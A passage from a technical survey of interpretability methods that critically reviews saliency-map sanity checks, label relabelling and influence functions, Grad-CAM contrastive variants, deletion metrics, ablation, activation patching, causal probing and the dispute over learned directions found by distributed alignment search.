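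The similarity arises partly because some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. The background of an MNIST image is black, with a value of zero, so the product is zero everywhere except on the digit. Maps from these methods will therefore show the outline of the digit whatever the network has learned.

It is less clear what a correct map for the second network should highlight. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that it should not highlight the parts of the image that distinguish the original classes. But a network that memorises random labels still has to tell the images apart, and MNIST images differ only in their strokes, so a map that highlights the strokes could be right for both networks.

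*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) found that the results of the companion test, which uses random weights, depend on the task. The study used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Only one object determined the label, so the correct maps were known. Simple gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant known for failing the companion test, both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights. The same problem could affect the test with random labels. The study's design also offers a better label intervention than shuffling, because switching the label from one object to the other lets researchers predict how the map should change, and not only that it should.

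Chaszczewicz concludes that failing the companion test does not show that a method ignores the weights in general. Sarpong and Commey regard both tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task.

### Relabelling a few examples

Changing a few labels can show which training examples a particular prediction depends on. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for the smallest set of labels that would reverse a prediction if someone changed them before training. Since trying every set would take far too long, they estimate the effect with an influence function, which approximates the result of retraining from the derivatives of the loss. If relabelling a set S changes the labels from y to y′, the change in the model's parameters w is approximately

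Δw ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ Σ_S [∇L(x, y′) − ∇L(x, y)],

where N is the number of training examples, L is the loss on one example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The bracket is the extra gradient from the new labels, and H⁻¹ converts it into the step that leads to the new minimum.

In one demonstration, researchers mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 posts in a hate speech dataset. The model then classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hate. The method traced the error to one training post, "TRUTH NO LIE", which they had mislabelled as hate.

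According to the estimate, changing fewer than 2% of the labels was often enough to reverse a prediction. When Yang and colleagues relabelled the examples and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 51–87% of cases, depending on the dataset. The models were logistic regressions, whose loss has a single minimum, as the derivation requires. Neural networks do not meet this condition. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that for networks, influence functions can track something other than the result of retraining. An influence score should therefore not be reported as the effect of changing a label unless someone has checked it by retraining.

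Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, retrain neural networks directly. They want to know whether a prediction about a person, such as a credit rating, depends on a few training labels that may be biased. With 10,000 examples, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels to flip, so they rank the labels first. The ranking combines two scores:

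- The weight of each label in a linear regression. A regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the weights show which labels matter most.
- The share of the network's neurons that are in the same state, active or inactive, for the training example and for the person in question.

The method then flips the top-ranked labels, retrains the model, and checks whether the prediction has changed. In a German credit dataset, trying every eligible label showed that flipping a single one could change the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The method found all 38 while trying at most a tenth of the labels, whereas choosing labels at random found 17. On four larger datasets, flipping up to 0.1% of the labels changed 9–22% of the predictions.

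If changing a label changes a prediction, the prediction depended on that label, but the label was not necessarily biased, because flipping a correct label can also change a prediction. Influence scores can help to find labels that are wrong. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), most of the deliberately flipped labels in MNIST and a set of chest X-rays had high scores for contributing to errors on test images.

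### Separating the labels from the luck of the run

Retraining has a large side effect: it can alter everything the network learns. If an analyst relabels the crossed sevens as ones, the new network may also treat other ones, uncrossed sevens and fours differently. As with ROAR, the result therefore concerns a different network and does not show which part of the original produced a prediction. The other changes may not show up in overall accuracy. When Yang and colleagues randomly relabelled up to 30% of a training set, accuracy hardly fell, but the number of labels that had to be changed to reverse a prediction clearly did.

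A second difficulty is that two networks trained on identical data usually differ. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. *f-INE* (2025) found that common influence methods gave the same example a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came late. If an analyst changes a label, retrains with a new seed and sees a different prediction, the new seed alone may have caused the difference.

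Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this problem by training networks several times on each of many random subsets of a dataset. They divided the variance in output caused by the seed by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The result was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They removed examples instead of relabelling them, but the seed affects both kinds of experiment.

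Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise. If λ is the ratio above and each subset has R runs, noise divides the correlation between predicted and measured effects by √(1 + λ/R). On CIFAR-10, a method that predicted the true effects perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Vary and colleagues show that it takes less compute to estimate the seed's variance from the spread among runs on the same subset and subtract its contribution. Two runs per subset are then enough for a fairly accurate result.

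This correction works for a score that summarises many subsets, but to measure the effect of one particular relabelling, an analyst has to train several networks on the original labels and several on the new ones, then compare the average outputs. If the output has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two averages of R runs has a standard error of σ√(2(1 − ρ)/R), where ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 50 independent runs on each side give a standard error of 0.02, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.02 reliably. Using the same 50 seeds on both sides would halve the standard error if ρ were 0.75.

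Using the same seed for both networks keeps the noise fixed, so the comparison gives the counterfactual for that run only. With another seed, the same change of label might have no effect. An auditor examining a deployed network may want the counterfactual, while someone deciding whether to correct a dataset needs the average effect over seeds.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the whole distribution of outputs across training runs, because the average can miss some effects. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A label could also matter by making a prediction stable, even if changing the label barely moved the average.

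Repeated retraining is feasible for small networks but not for the largest ones. *LoRIF* (2026) ranks training examples by their influence on models with up to 70 billion parameters. To test the rankings without retraining, it trains the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measures the effect. On a small version of GPT-2, where retraining was possible, the two tests mostly agreed on which ranking methods were better. This supports using further training to compare ranking methods, but further training does not measure the effect of having trained on different labels from the start.

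## Changing the label in a trained network's loss

An analyst can study a trained network by changing the label in its loss instead of retraining it on new labels. Suppose a network has classified a bird as a spoonbill. The analyst computes the loss as if the correct label were "flamingo", and the gradient of this loss shows which small changes inside the network would make "flamingo" more or less likely. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

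AlRegib and Prabhushankar base their observed explanations on such gradients because, like Lopez-Paz and colleagues, they consider it impractical to run every intervention on the data. They define an observed explanation as any function that maximises P(T | Y), where Y is a class and T stands for the learned features that lead the network to that class. Y can also be a class that the network did not choose.

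### Three questions about a prediction

If P is the class that the network predicts and Q is another class, an explanation can answer one of three questions. The authors illustrate them with heatmaps of a photograph that contains a bullmastiff and a cat:

- "Why P?" asks which features support the prediction. The map highlights the dog's face.
- "What if not P?" asks what the network would have relied on without those features. The map highlights the cat.
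- "Why P, rather than Q?" asks which features separate the prediction from a chosen alternative. With "boxer" as Q, the map highlights the bullmastiff's heavy jowls and the cat.

People can choose Q to fit their question. An ornithologist who knows that spoonbills and flamingos both have pink, round bodies learns little from a map that highlights the spoonbill's body, but may learn something from a map that contrasts the two birds.

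AlRegib and Prabhushankar write "What if not P?" as an intervention on the features, P(do(T) | Y), and "Why P, rather than Q?" as an intervention on the label, P(T | do(Y)). Whether this notation fits depends on how they compute the maps.

### Grad-CAM and its two variants

All three maps come from Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network consists of channels, each of which is a coarse grid of activations laid over the image. Let A^k_uv be the activation of channel k at position (u, v), and let y_c be the network's score for class c before it converts the scores to probabilities. Grad-CAM has four steps:

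1. Calculate ∂y_c/∂A^k_uv, the rate at which the score changes with each activation.
2. Average these rates over all positions in a channel to get the channel's weight, α_k.
3. Add up the weighted activations at each position: S_c(u, v) = Σ_k α_k A^k_uv.
4. Replace negative values with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The map for "Why P?" is therefore max(0, S_P). Selvaraju and colleagues also proposed reversing the sign of the gradients in the first step, which gives max(0, −S_P). AlRegib and Prabhushankar call this version Counterfactual-CAM.

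Contrast-CAM comes from Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*. It replaces the score y_c in the first step with a loss J(P, Q). For a classifier this is the cross-entropy loss with Q as the label,

J = −log p_Q = −y_Q + log Σ_j exp(y_j),

where p_Q is the probability that the network gives to Q. The loss is larger when Q is less likely, so the map highlights activations that count against Q. Applying the chain rule to J shows how Contrast-CAM is related to Grad-CAM. The map is

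max(0, Σ_j p_j S_j − S_Q),

which is close to max(0, S_P − S_Q) if the network is nearly certain of P.

Here is an invented example, in which a network is nearly certain that a photograph shows a bicycle and the contrast class is "motorcycle".

| Part of the image | S for "bicycle" | S for "motorcycle" | Grad-CAM | Counterfactual-CAM | Contrast-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
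| Pedals | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Car | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grad-CAM mainly highlights the wheels. Contrast-CAM leaves them out because they support both classes equally, and highlights the pedals.

The formula also helps explain a result that Prabhushankar and colleagues report for ImageNet. Most of the 999 possible contrasts for a picture of a bullmastiff gave the same map. The method highlighted the dog's face for contrast classes such as "golf ball" and "minibus", presumably because S for such classes varies little across the picture. The contrast with "boxer", a similar breed, gave a different map that highlighted the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues also set Q to the predicted class itself. The map then shows what keeps the network from being fully certain, and it highlighted the cat in the picture.

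An inactive channel adds nothing to any of these maps, whatever its weight. This matters when the proposed explanation is a feature missing from the image. Contrast-CAM highlights the spoonbill's neck when the contrast is a flamingo, which the authors take to mean that the network detected the lack of an S-shaped neck. But a channel that responded only to S-shaped necks would be inactive in this image. The highlight has to come from channels that respond to something the spoonbill's neck does have, and the person looking at the map infers that the S-shape is missing.

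### Rock faults and traffic signs

Seismic images are one of AlRegib and Prabhushankar's main examples, because nobody can rearrange underground rock to see how a network's output changes. They used a ResNet-18 that classifies images from the Netherlands F3 block as faults (fractures in the rock), salt domes, horizons (continuous layers) or chaotic regions. For an image of a fault, Grad-CAM highlighted a general area that could also be mistaken for a salt dome. Contrast-CAM, with "salt dome" as the contrast, highlighted the line of the fault. Counterfactual-CAM highlighted horizons, and AlRegib and Prabhushankar conclude that the network would have chosen "horizons" if there had been no fault.

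That conclusion is a prediction about an intervention, and it could be tested. An analyst cannot alter the rock, but can paint continuous layers over the fault in the image and run the network again.

In another case, the authors asked why a network had classified a traffic sign as a turn prohibition rather than a stop sign. Most people would point out that the word STOP is missing, but Contrast-CAM highlighted the bottom left corner. Of the 14 signs in the dataset, only the stop sign has its many-sided shape, so the authors suggest that the network identifies stop signs by a straight edge in that corner. This hypothesis is useful, and the Grad-CAM map did not suggest it. Drawing the edge onto the sign, and separately adding the word, would show which raises the score for "stop".

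These are selected examples, a problem the authors recognise. Their review includes ten methods that rely on people's judgements of the maps, and by their count only three were tested in randomised trials. They also knew of no metrics designed for counterfactual or contrastive maps. Grad-CAM itself has had more outside scrutiny, and was one of the two methods that passed both randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

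### What the gradient measures

The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is an interventional quantity. It measures how fast the score would change if someone raised that activation slightly and left the rest of the layer alone. An observed explanation is therefore not observational in Pearl's sense, since it does not describe how often features and classes occur together. An analyst can compute it from a single image.

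How well the gradient predicts the effect of a larger change depends on the layers that follow. A ResNet averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then applies a linear formula, so the gradient is constant, and setting all activations at position (u, v) to zero would lower y_c by exactly S_c(u, v). The seismic network works this way. VGG-16, the network in the bullmastiff example, has several nonlinear layers after the last convolutional one, so S_c(u, v) only approximates this effect.

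Even where S_c is exact, Counterfactual-CAM highlights whatever lowers the score for "bullmastiff", which does not answer the question "What if the bullmastiff were not there?" The cat may lower that score, but without the dog, the network might rely on something that never affected it. Suppose the bicycle photograph also contains a fire hydrant, with S = 0 for "bicycle". Without the bicycle, the network might predict "hydrant", but Counterfactual-CAM would not highlight the hydrant.

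Contrast-CAM has a similar limit in networks that output a number instead of a class. Prabhushankar and colleagues applied it to a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, using the squared error (s − q)² between the rating s and a target q. The gradient of this loss is 2(s − q) times the gradient of s, so for a single rating, every target above s gives the same map apart from its brightness. "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" and "Why 0.58, rather than 1?" would then have the same answer. They did get different maps for a compressed picture of a lighthouse, where the map for 0.75 highlighted only the lighthouse and the map for 1 also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky. This is probably because their network rates small patches separately. A patch of sky rated 0.8, for example, would be above the target of 0.75 but below the target of 1.

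The group also describes contrast as the change that the network itself would need in order to predict Q. This is the gradient with respect to the weights, not the activations, and it holds different information. In the final layer, the gradient for the weights of class j is

(p_j − 1) × h if j = Q, and p_j × h otherwise,

where h is the list of features that the layer receives. If the network is nearly certain of P, this gives h for P, −h for Q and almost nothing for the other classes. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, show this pattern for a handwritten 5. Whichever digit they chose as the contrast, the same negative values appeared, only in a different row. A final-layer gradient of this kind describes the image, but it does not show which features distinguish a 5 from a 0. The gradients in Contrast-CAM can show this, because they pass through the weights of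 both classes.

### Reading the do-notation

P(T | do(Y)) cannot have Pearl's meaning if Y is the network's prediction. The features produce the prediction, so setting the prediction would not change them, just as changing an annotator's label does not change a finished drawing. P(T | do(Y = flamingo)) would therefore equal P(T) and be the same for every contrast class, but the maps differ between classes. If Y is instead the species of the bird in front of the camera, do(Y = flamingo) would produce the features of flamingo pictures, and a heatmap for a picture of a spoonbill does not estimate those features either.

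The intervention on Y can be taken literally if Y is the label in the loss. The features determine the scores, and the scores and the label determine the loss. Setting the label to "flamingo" changes the loss and nothing else, as Pearl's definition requires. Contrast-CAM shows how this new loss would respond to small changes in the activations.

A more basic problem with P(do(T) | Y) is that it treats do(T) as an event with a probability. In Pearl's notation, do(T = t) states what someone has done, so it belongs after the bar, among the conditions. The question "What if not P?" corresponds more naturally to P(Y | do(T = t′)), the probability of each class after someone has set the features to other values. Computing this requires changing the features and running the rest of the network, which Counterfactual-CAM does not do.

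AlRegib and Prabhushankar do not present the maps as causal. They call their explanations "not interventionist from a causal perspective" and say the expression for counterfactuals is only conceptually similar to their method. They also stress that the highlighted features need not be causes. The spoonbill's body, for instance, is a feature that flamingos share. They argue that observed explanations are available where interventions on the data are not, and that even a non-causal answer is informative if the question is relevant.

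This defence works better for contrasts than for counterfactuals. Prabhushankar and AlRegib themselves write in *Introspective Learning* that counterfactual questions cannot be answered without intervening in the data, and they use only contrastive questions.

### Whether three maps are complete

AlRegib and Prabhushankar argue that the three kinds of explanation together are complete, in the sense that they account for all of a network's class probabilities. Their proof concerns a network with two classes, say "dog" and "cat", whose probabilities add up to 1. Let F be the features that the network uses for "dog" and G those it uses for "cat". The law of total probability and Bayes' theorem give

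1 = P(F | dog) P(dog) + P(not F | dog) P(dog) + P(G | cat) P(cat) + P(not G | cat) P(cat).

The authors assign the term with F to Grad-CAM, the term with G to Contrast-CAM, and the two terms with "not" to Counterfactual-CAM. They conclude that the sum of the three maps is a complete explanation.

The equation is correct, but it holds for any F and G. Suppose P(dog) is 0.7. If F is present in 80% of the dog cases, the two dog terms are 0.56 and 0.14. If F is instead "the top left pixel is dark", and this is true in 10% of the dog cases, the terms are 0.07 and 0.63. Both pairs add up to 0.7. Since the equation also holds for an irrelevant pixel, it cannot show that a set of maps has captured what the network uses.

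The argument also requires the maps to maximise all the terms at once, but P(F | dog) and P(not F | dog) add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Nothing in the equation connects P(G | cat) with Contrast-CAM, either. P(G | cat) concerns the features of cats, which would answer "Why cat?" The paper defines a contrastive explanation by features in the overlap between two classes, and the equation does not include that overlap.

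The paper cites the seismic example as visual confirmation because the three maps together cover the whole image. This coverage follows from the formulas. Grad-CAM keeps the positive values of S_P and Counterfactual-CAM keeps the negative ones, so together they cover every position where S_P is not zero, even in a network with random weights.

Before negative values are set to zero, Counterfactual-CAM is Grad-CAM with the sign reversed, and Contrast-CAM is a weighted sum of Grad-CAM maps. An analyst can therefore calculate both from the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps for every class, with negative values included. In a ResNet, those signed maps also determine how every score changes when any group of positions in the last layer is set to zero, but not how the network would respond to changes in the pixels.

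*Introspective Learning*, a later paper from the same group, counts many more than three possible questions. It includes contrasts with several classes at once and questions about predictions the network did not make, which gives up to N × 2^N questions for N classes, or 10,240 for ten classes. Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe the gradients they use as only one possible set of features for answering these questions.

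### Gains on distorted and unfamiliar images

As evidence for their approach, AlRegib and Prabhushankar report that adding contrastive features to a network's ordinary ones improved accuracy by 4% on CIFAR-10-C and 5.2% on Office. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. Office has images of 31 classes of object, which come from a webcam, a better camera or Amazon's website, and the network is trained on one source and tested on another.

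*Introspective Learning* gives the details of such a method. Prabhushankar and AlRegib calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights and pass it to a second, small network. They train this second network on undistorted images to predict the class. These are some of the results:

| Network and test images | Accuracy without the second network | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
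| ResNet-18, undistorted CIFAR-10 | 91.02% | 90.93% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 67.89% | 71.4% |
| Network trained with AugMix, CIFAR-10-C | 89.85% | 89.89% |

AugMix makes a network more robust by training it on many altered versions of each image. The method therefore helps most when the test images are unlike the training images and the original network is not already robust. On Office, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 2.6 percentage points in the other. The largest gain was 13.6 points. Confidence also matched accuracy more closely with the second network, even with AugMix.

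The extra layers alone do not explain the improvement, because adding layers to the ordinary features instead reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to below 67.89%. The gradients are evidently useful inputs for a classifier, but this is weak evidence for the heatmaps. The second network never receives a heatmap, and the preferred version uses squared error with the same constant target, m, for every class, so it does not isolate a single contrast. The gradient for class j is then proportional to (y_j − m) × h, which multiplies each feature by a shifted class score. A classifier could benefit from these products even if no heatmap made from gradients were a correct answer to "Why P, rather than Q?"

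### Testing maps by hiding pixels

An example from AlRegib and Prabhushankar shows that a map can score well and still miss the signs a doctor would look for. They used a scan from a patient with COVID-19, on which a red circle marks the signs of the disease. They compared Grad-CAM with Causal-CAM, a method from *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2021) that uses contrastive and counterfactual maps to separate out features of the context. Both maps missed the circled region. When they masked the scan according to each map, the network still classified it correctly, and more confidently with Causal-CAM, so deletion and insertion metrics favoured Causal-CAM.

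They conclude that the network had learned to use the wrong features and that the metrics failed to reveal it. The conclusion about the network is plausible for this scan, but the metrics are designed to measure whether the highlighted parts affect the network's output, not whether those parts are medically relevant. If a network relies on an irrelevant part of a scan, a correct explanation should highlight that part.

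Ratings by doctors call for the same caution. In *Accelerating COVID-19 Differential Diagnosis with Explainable Ultrasound Image Analysis* (2020), two experts scored class activation maps, a simpler predecessor of Grad-CAM, for lung ultrasound videos that a network had classified correctly. The average score was 2.05 for bacterial pneumonia, 0 for healthy lungs and −0.25 for COVID-19. The low score for COVID-19 could mean that the maps misrepresented the network, or that the network used something other than the signs the experts looked for.

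In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) set out to show that deletion and insertion scores can mislead. Their interventional method, SHAPE, hides random parts of an image 6,000 times and measures how much the class score changes. A pixel's importance is the average change over the runs in which it was hidden. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. SHAPE's maps beat Grad-CAM's on both, even though they are mostly scattered blotches that people cannot interpret.

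| Network | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, SHAPE | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.684 | 0.771 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.174 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.614 | 0.731 | 0.118 | 0.101 |

Chowdhury and colleagues take this as evidence against the metrics and recommend that people judge the maps. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a map is wrong if people cannot read it, and the stop sign example gives reason to doubt this. SHAPE and the deletion test both hide pixels, so it is unsurprising that SHAPE does well. Its maps may accurately show how the network reacts to hidden pixels. It is less clear how much those reactions help explain the network's behavior on ordinary images, since each mask hides about 90% of the picture on average and few training images look like that.

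Grad-CAM needs one backward pass through the network, while SHAPE needs thousands of runs. But the results show that gradient methods such as Grad-CAM predict the effect of removing pixels less well than SHAPE does.

### Using contrasts to measure uncertainty

In later work, the group uses contrastive maps to judge other explanations. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) makes one contrastive map for each class to which the network gives a probability above 0.00001, then calculates the variance of these maps at each pixel and calls it the uncertainty of the explanation. In the Contrast-CAM formula, the term Σ_j p_j S_j is the same for every Q, so before negative values are set to zero, the variance measures how much the Grad-CAM maps of the candidate classes differ.

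The authors tested this on 500 ImageNet images with six networks and four explanation methods. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the explanation and its uncertainty overlapped more when the network's prediction was wrong. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, for example, the average overlap was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both exceptions came from the Swin Transformer, the most accurate of the six networks. One occurred with a variant called Grad-CAM++, and the authors attribute it to enlarging a coarse 7 × 7 grid, which creates spurious overlaps. Raising the threshold at which a pixel counts as highlighted from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the result from 14% less overlap for wrong predictions to 25% more. This supports their explanation, but it also means the direction of the result can depend on a setting the analyst chooses.

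A large overlap may therefore be a sign that a prediction is wrong, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib point out that calculating it does not require the true label. A large overlap is not evidence that the explanation is wrong, since a map can correctly show what led a network to a mistake. To be useful for detecting wrong predictions, the overlap would also have to identify them better than the network's own class probabilities, which require no maps.

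## Setting features inside the network

The gradients used in Grad-CAM and its variants predict the effect of small changes to a network's activations. An analyst can also measure the effect of a change directly by running the network up to some layer, overwriting some of the activations there, and then running the remaining layers. This carries out do(H = h) exactly for any set of activations H. The difficulties are choosing the value h and finding out what H represents.

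### Information a network carries but does not use

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Its accuracy is an observational quantity, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network that makes this easy to see. It has one input, x, and three hidden values:

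h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, and h₁ equals the output on every input. But setting h₁ to another value does not change the output, because h₁'s outgoing weight is zero. The input confounds h₁ and the output, just as the bicycle confounded the car and the score. In a large network, an earlier layer can be the confounder. Joshi and colleagues note that a layer's activations may predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and refusal.

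The opposite can happen too. Because h₂ is zero for every input, a probe gets no information from it, but setting h₂ to 1 would raise the output by 2.

### Ablation

Ablation overwrites a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The component might be a neuron, a layer, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. Researchers usually set the activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input drawn at random, which is called resampling.

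The choice can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's value, h, is 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural. Later layers calculate 3 × (h − 5), which is −3 for singular subjects and +3 for plural ones. A positive number favours a plural verb.

- Zero gives −15. Instead of removing the information, it acts as a "singular" signal five times as strong as any real one.
- The average, 5, gives 0 and leaves the verb undecided, although no sentence produces a 5.
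- Resampling gives −3 or +3, both of which occur naturally. But if half of all subjects are plural, half of the new values will match the old ones, which halves the average change.

### Compensation by other components

If an ablation has little effect, the network may not have needed the component, or other components may have made up for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate.

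A network can compensate without a dedicated backup. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, lower the score of the most likely next word. If they lower it less when an earlier layer contributes less, they offset part of the resulting drop in the score.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to a score, and a later layer adds 1.5 more than usual when the head is ablated. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 0.5. This is the correct total effect of the ablation, but it understates the head's contribution to the original run. To measure the direct contribution, an analyst can ablate the head and hold the later layers at their original values, which lowers the score by 2.

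No fixed correction works for compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that after a single head is ablated, compensation is usually incomplete, varies between prompts, and sometimes overshoots.

### Activation patching on a small sum

Ablating a component does not show what it represents, even when the effect is large. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, can provide better evidence. The analyst copies an activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. If the analyst chooses the two inputs well, each hypothesis about what the activation represents predicts a different output.

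A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, and that a hidden state called L3 holds the intermediate sum. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base, [1, 3, 5]. The output is 9, and the intermediate sum should be 4.
2. Run it on the source, [4, 5, 6]. The output is 15, and the intermediate sum should be 9.
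3. Run it on the base again, but overwrite L3 with its value from the source run.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, 9 + 5 = 14.

Other hypotheses about L3 predict other outputs:

| What L3 holds | Output after the patch |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |
| The third number | 10 |
| The second number | 11 |
| The first number | 12 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
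| The sum of all three numbers | 15 |

A badly chosen source would make the test less informative. With [3, 5, 7], for example, the output would be 11 whichever one of the three input numbers L3 held. Analysts therefore repeat the test on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. A network can add perfectly and still have a low score, because it may compute the sum in a different way.

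The Stanford group also trains networks to pass this test, so that L3 holds the intermediate sum. This is useful for building a network with a known structure, but it does not explain one that is already trained. For an existing network, the analyst has to search for the right place to patch, often using gradients to speed up the search.

### Erasing or flipping a property

Patching requires a suitable second input, but methods based on probes edit the activations without one. If a probe can classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural, an analyst can erase that property with a method such as INLP, which removes the directions that predict it. The analyst can also flip the property by moving the activations across the probe's decision boundary. Either edit might leave traces of the old value or change other properties.

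In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how fully an edit changes the target property (completeness) and how well it leaves other properties alone (selectivity). To judge the edits, they train separate validation probes on different sentences, chosen so that the properties are independent of each other.

Let P be a validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and P* the ideal probabilities. After a flip, P* gives the new value a probability of 1. After an erasure, it gives all k possible values the same probability. Completeness is

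1 − δ(P, P*) for a flip, and 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(P, P*) for an erasure,

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For example, if the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an erasure, δ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2. Selectivity compares the probabilities for another property before and after the edit in a similar way. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either of them is low.

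They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). These are the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
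|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flip, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flip, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Flip, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Flip, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Flipping was more complete than erasing in every case, even though AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the idea of erasure is itself the problem. Replacing "boy" with "boys" flips the number of the subject, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. The validation probes were therefore never trained on anything like an erased activation, so the low scores could come from information that the edit left behind or from probes that fail on unfamiliar activations.

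No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear flips did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so the edits may have changed other properties that nobody measured.

A completeness of 1.00 means that a probe classifies the altered representation as plural, but it does not guarantee that BERT processes it as plural. For AlterRep, the evidence that BERT does comes from its verb choices, which were normally correct 98.6% of the time but almost never correct after AlterRep was applied in most settings.

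### The dispute over learned directions

A feature may be a direction that runs across many neurons, so patching individual neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction instead. It adjusts a unit vector v until patching along v produces the output that the analyst's hypothesis predicts. If b is the base activation and s the source activation, the patched activation is

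b + [(s − b) · v] v.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can succeed without finding a feature that the network uses. In their toy network, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But this second patch works by using the difference in h₁, which does not affect the output, to activate h₂. They call h₂ dormant, since it is zero for every input unless patched.

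Researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving milk to someone, the model uses the order of the first two names to predict "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP layer they studied. They patched the order of the names from one sentence into another and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. A fall of 100% means the preference has disappeared on average.

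| What they patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

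The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the residual stream is a real feature, while the direction in the MLP layer works mainly through a dormant pathway.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, argues that removing the ignored part is a bad test because it also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the ignored part of the h₃ direction is large, and patching along what remains gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

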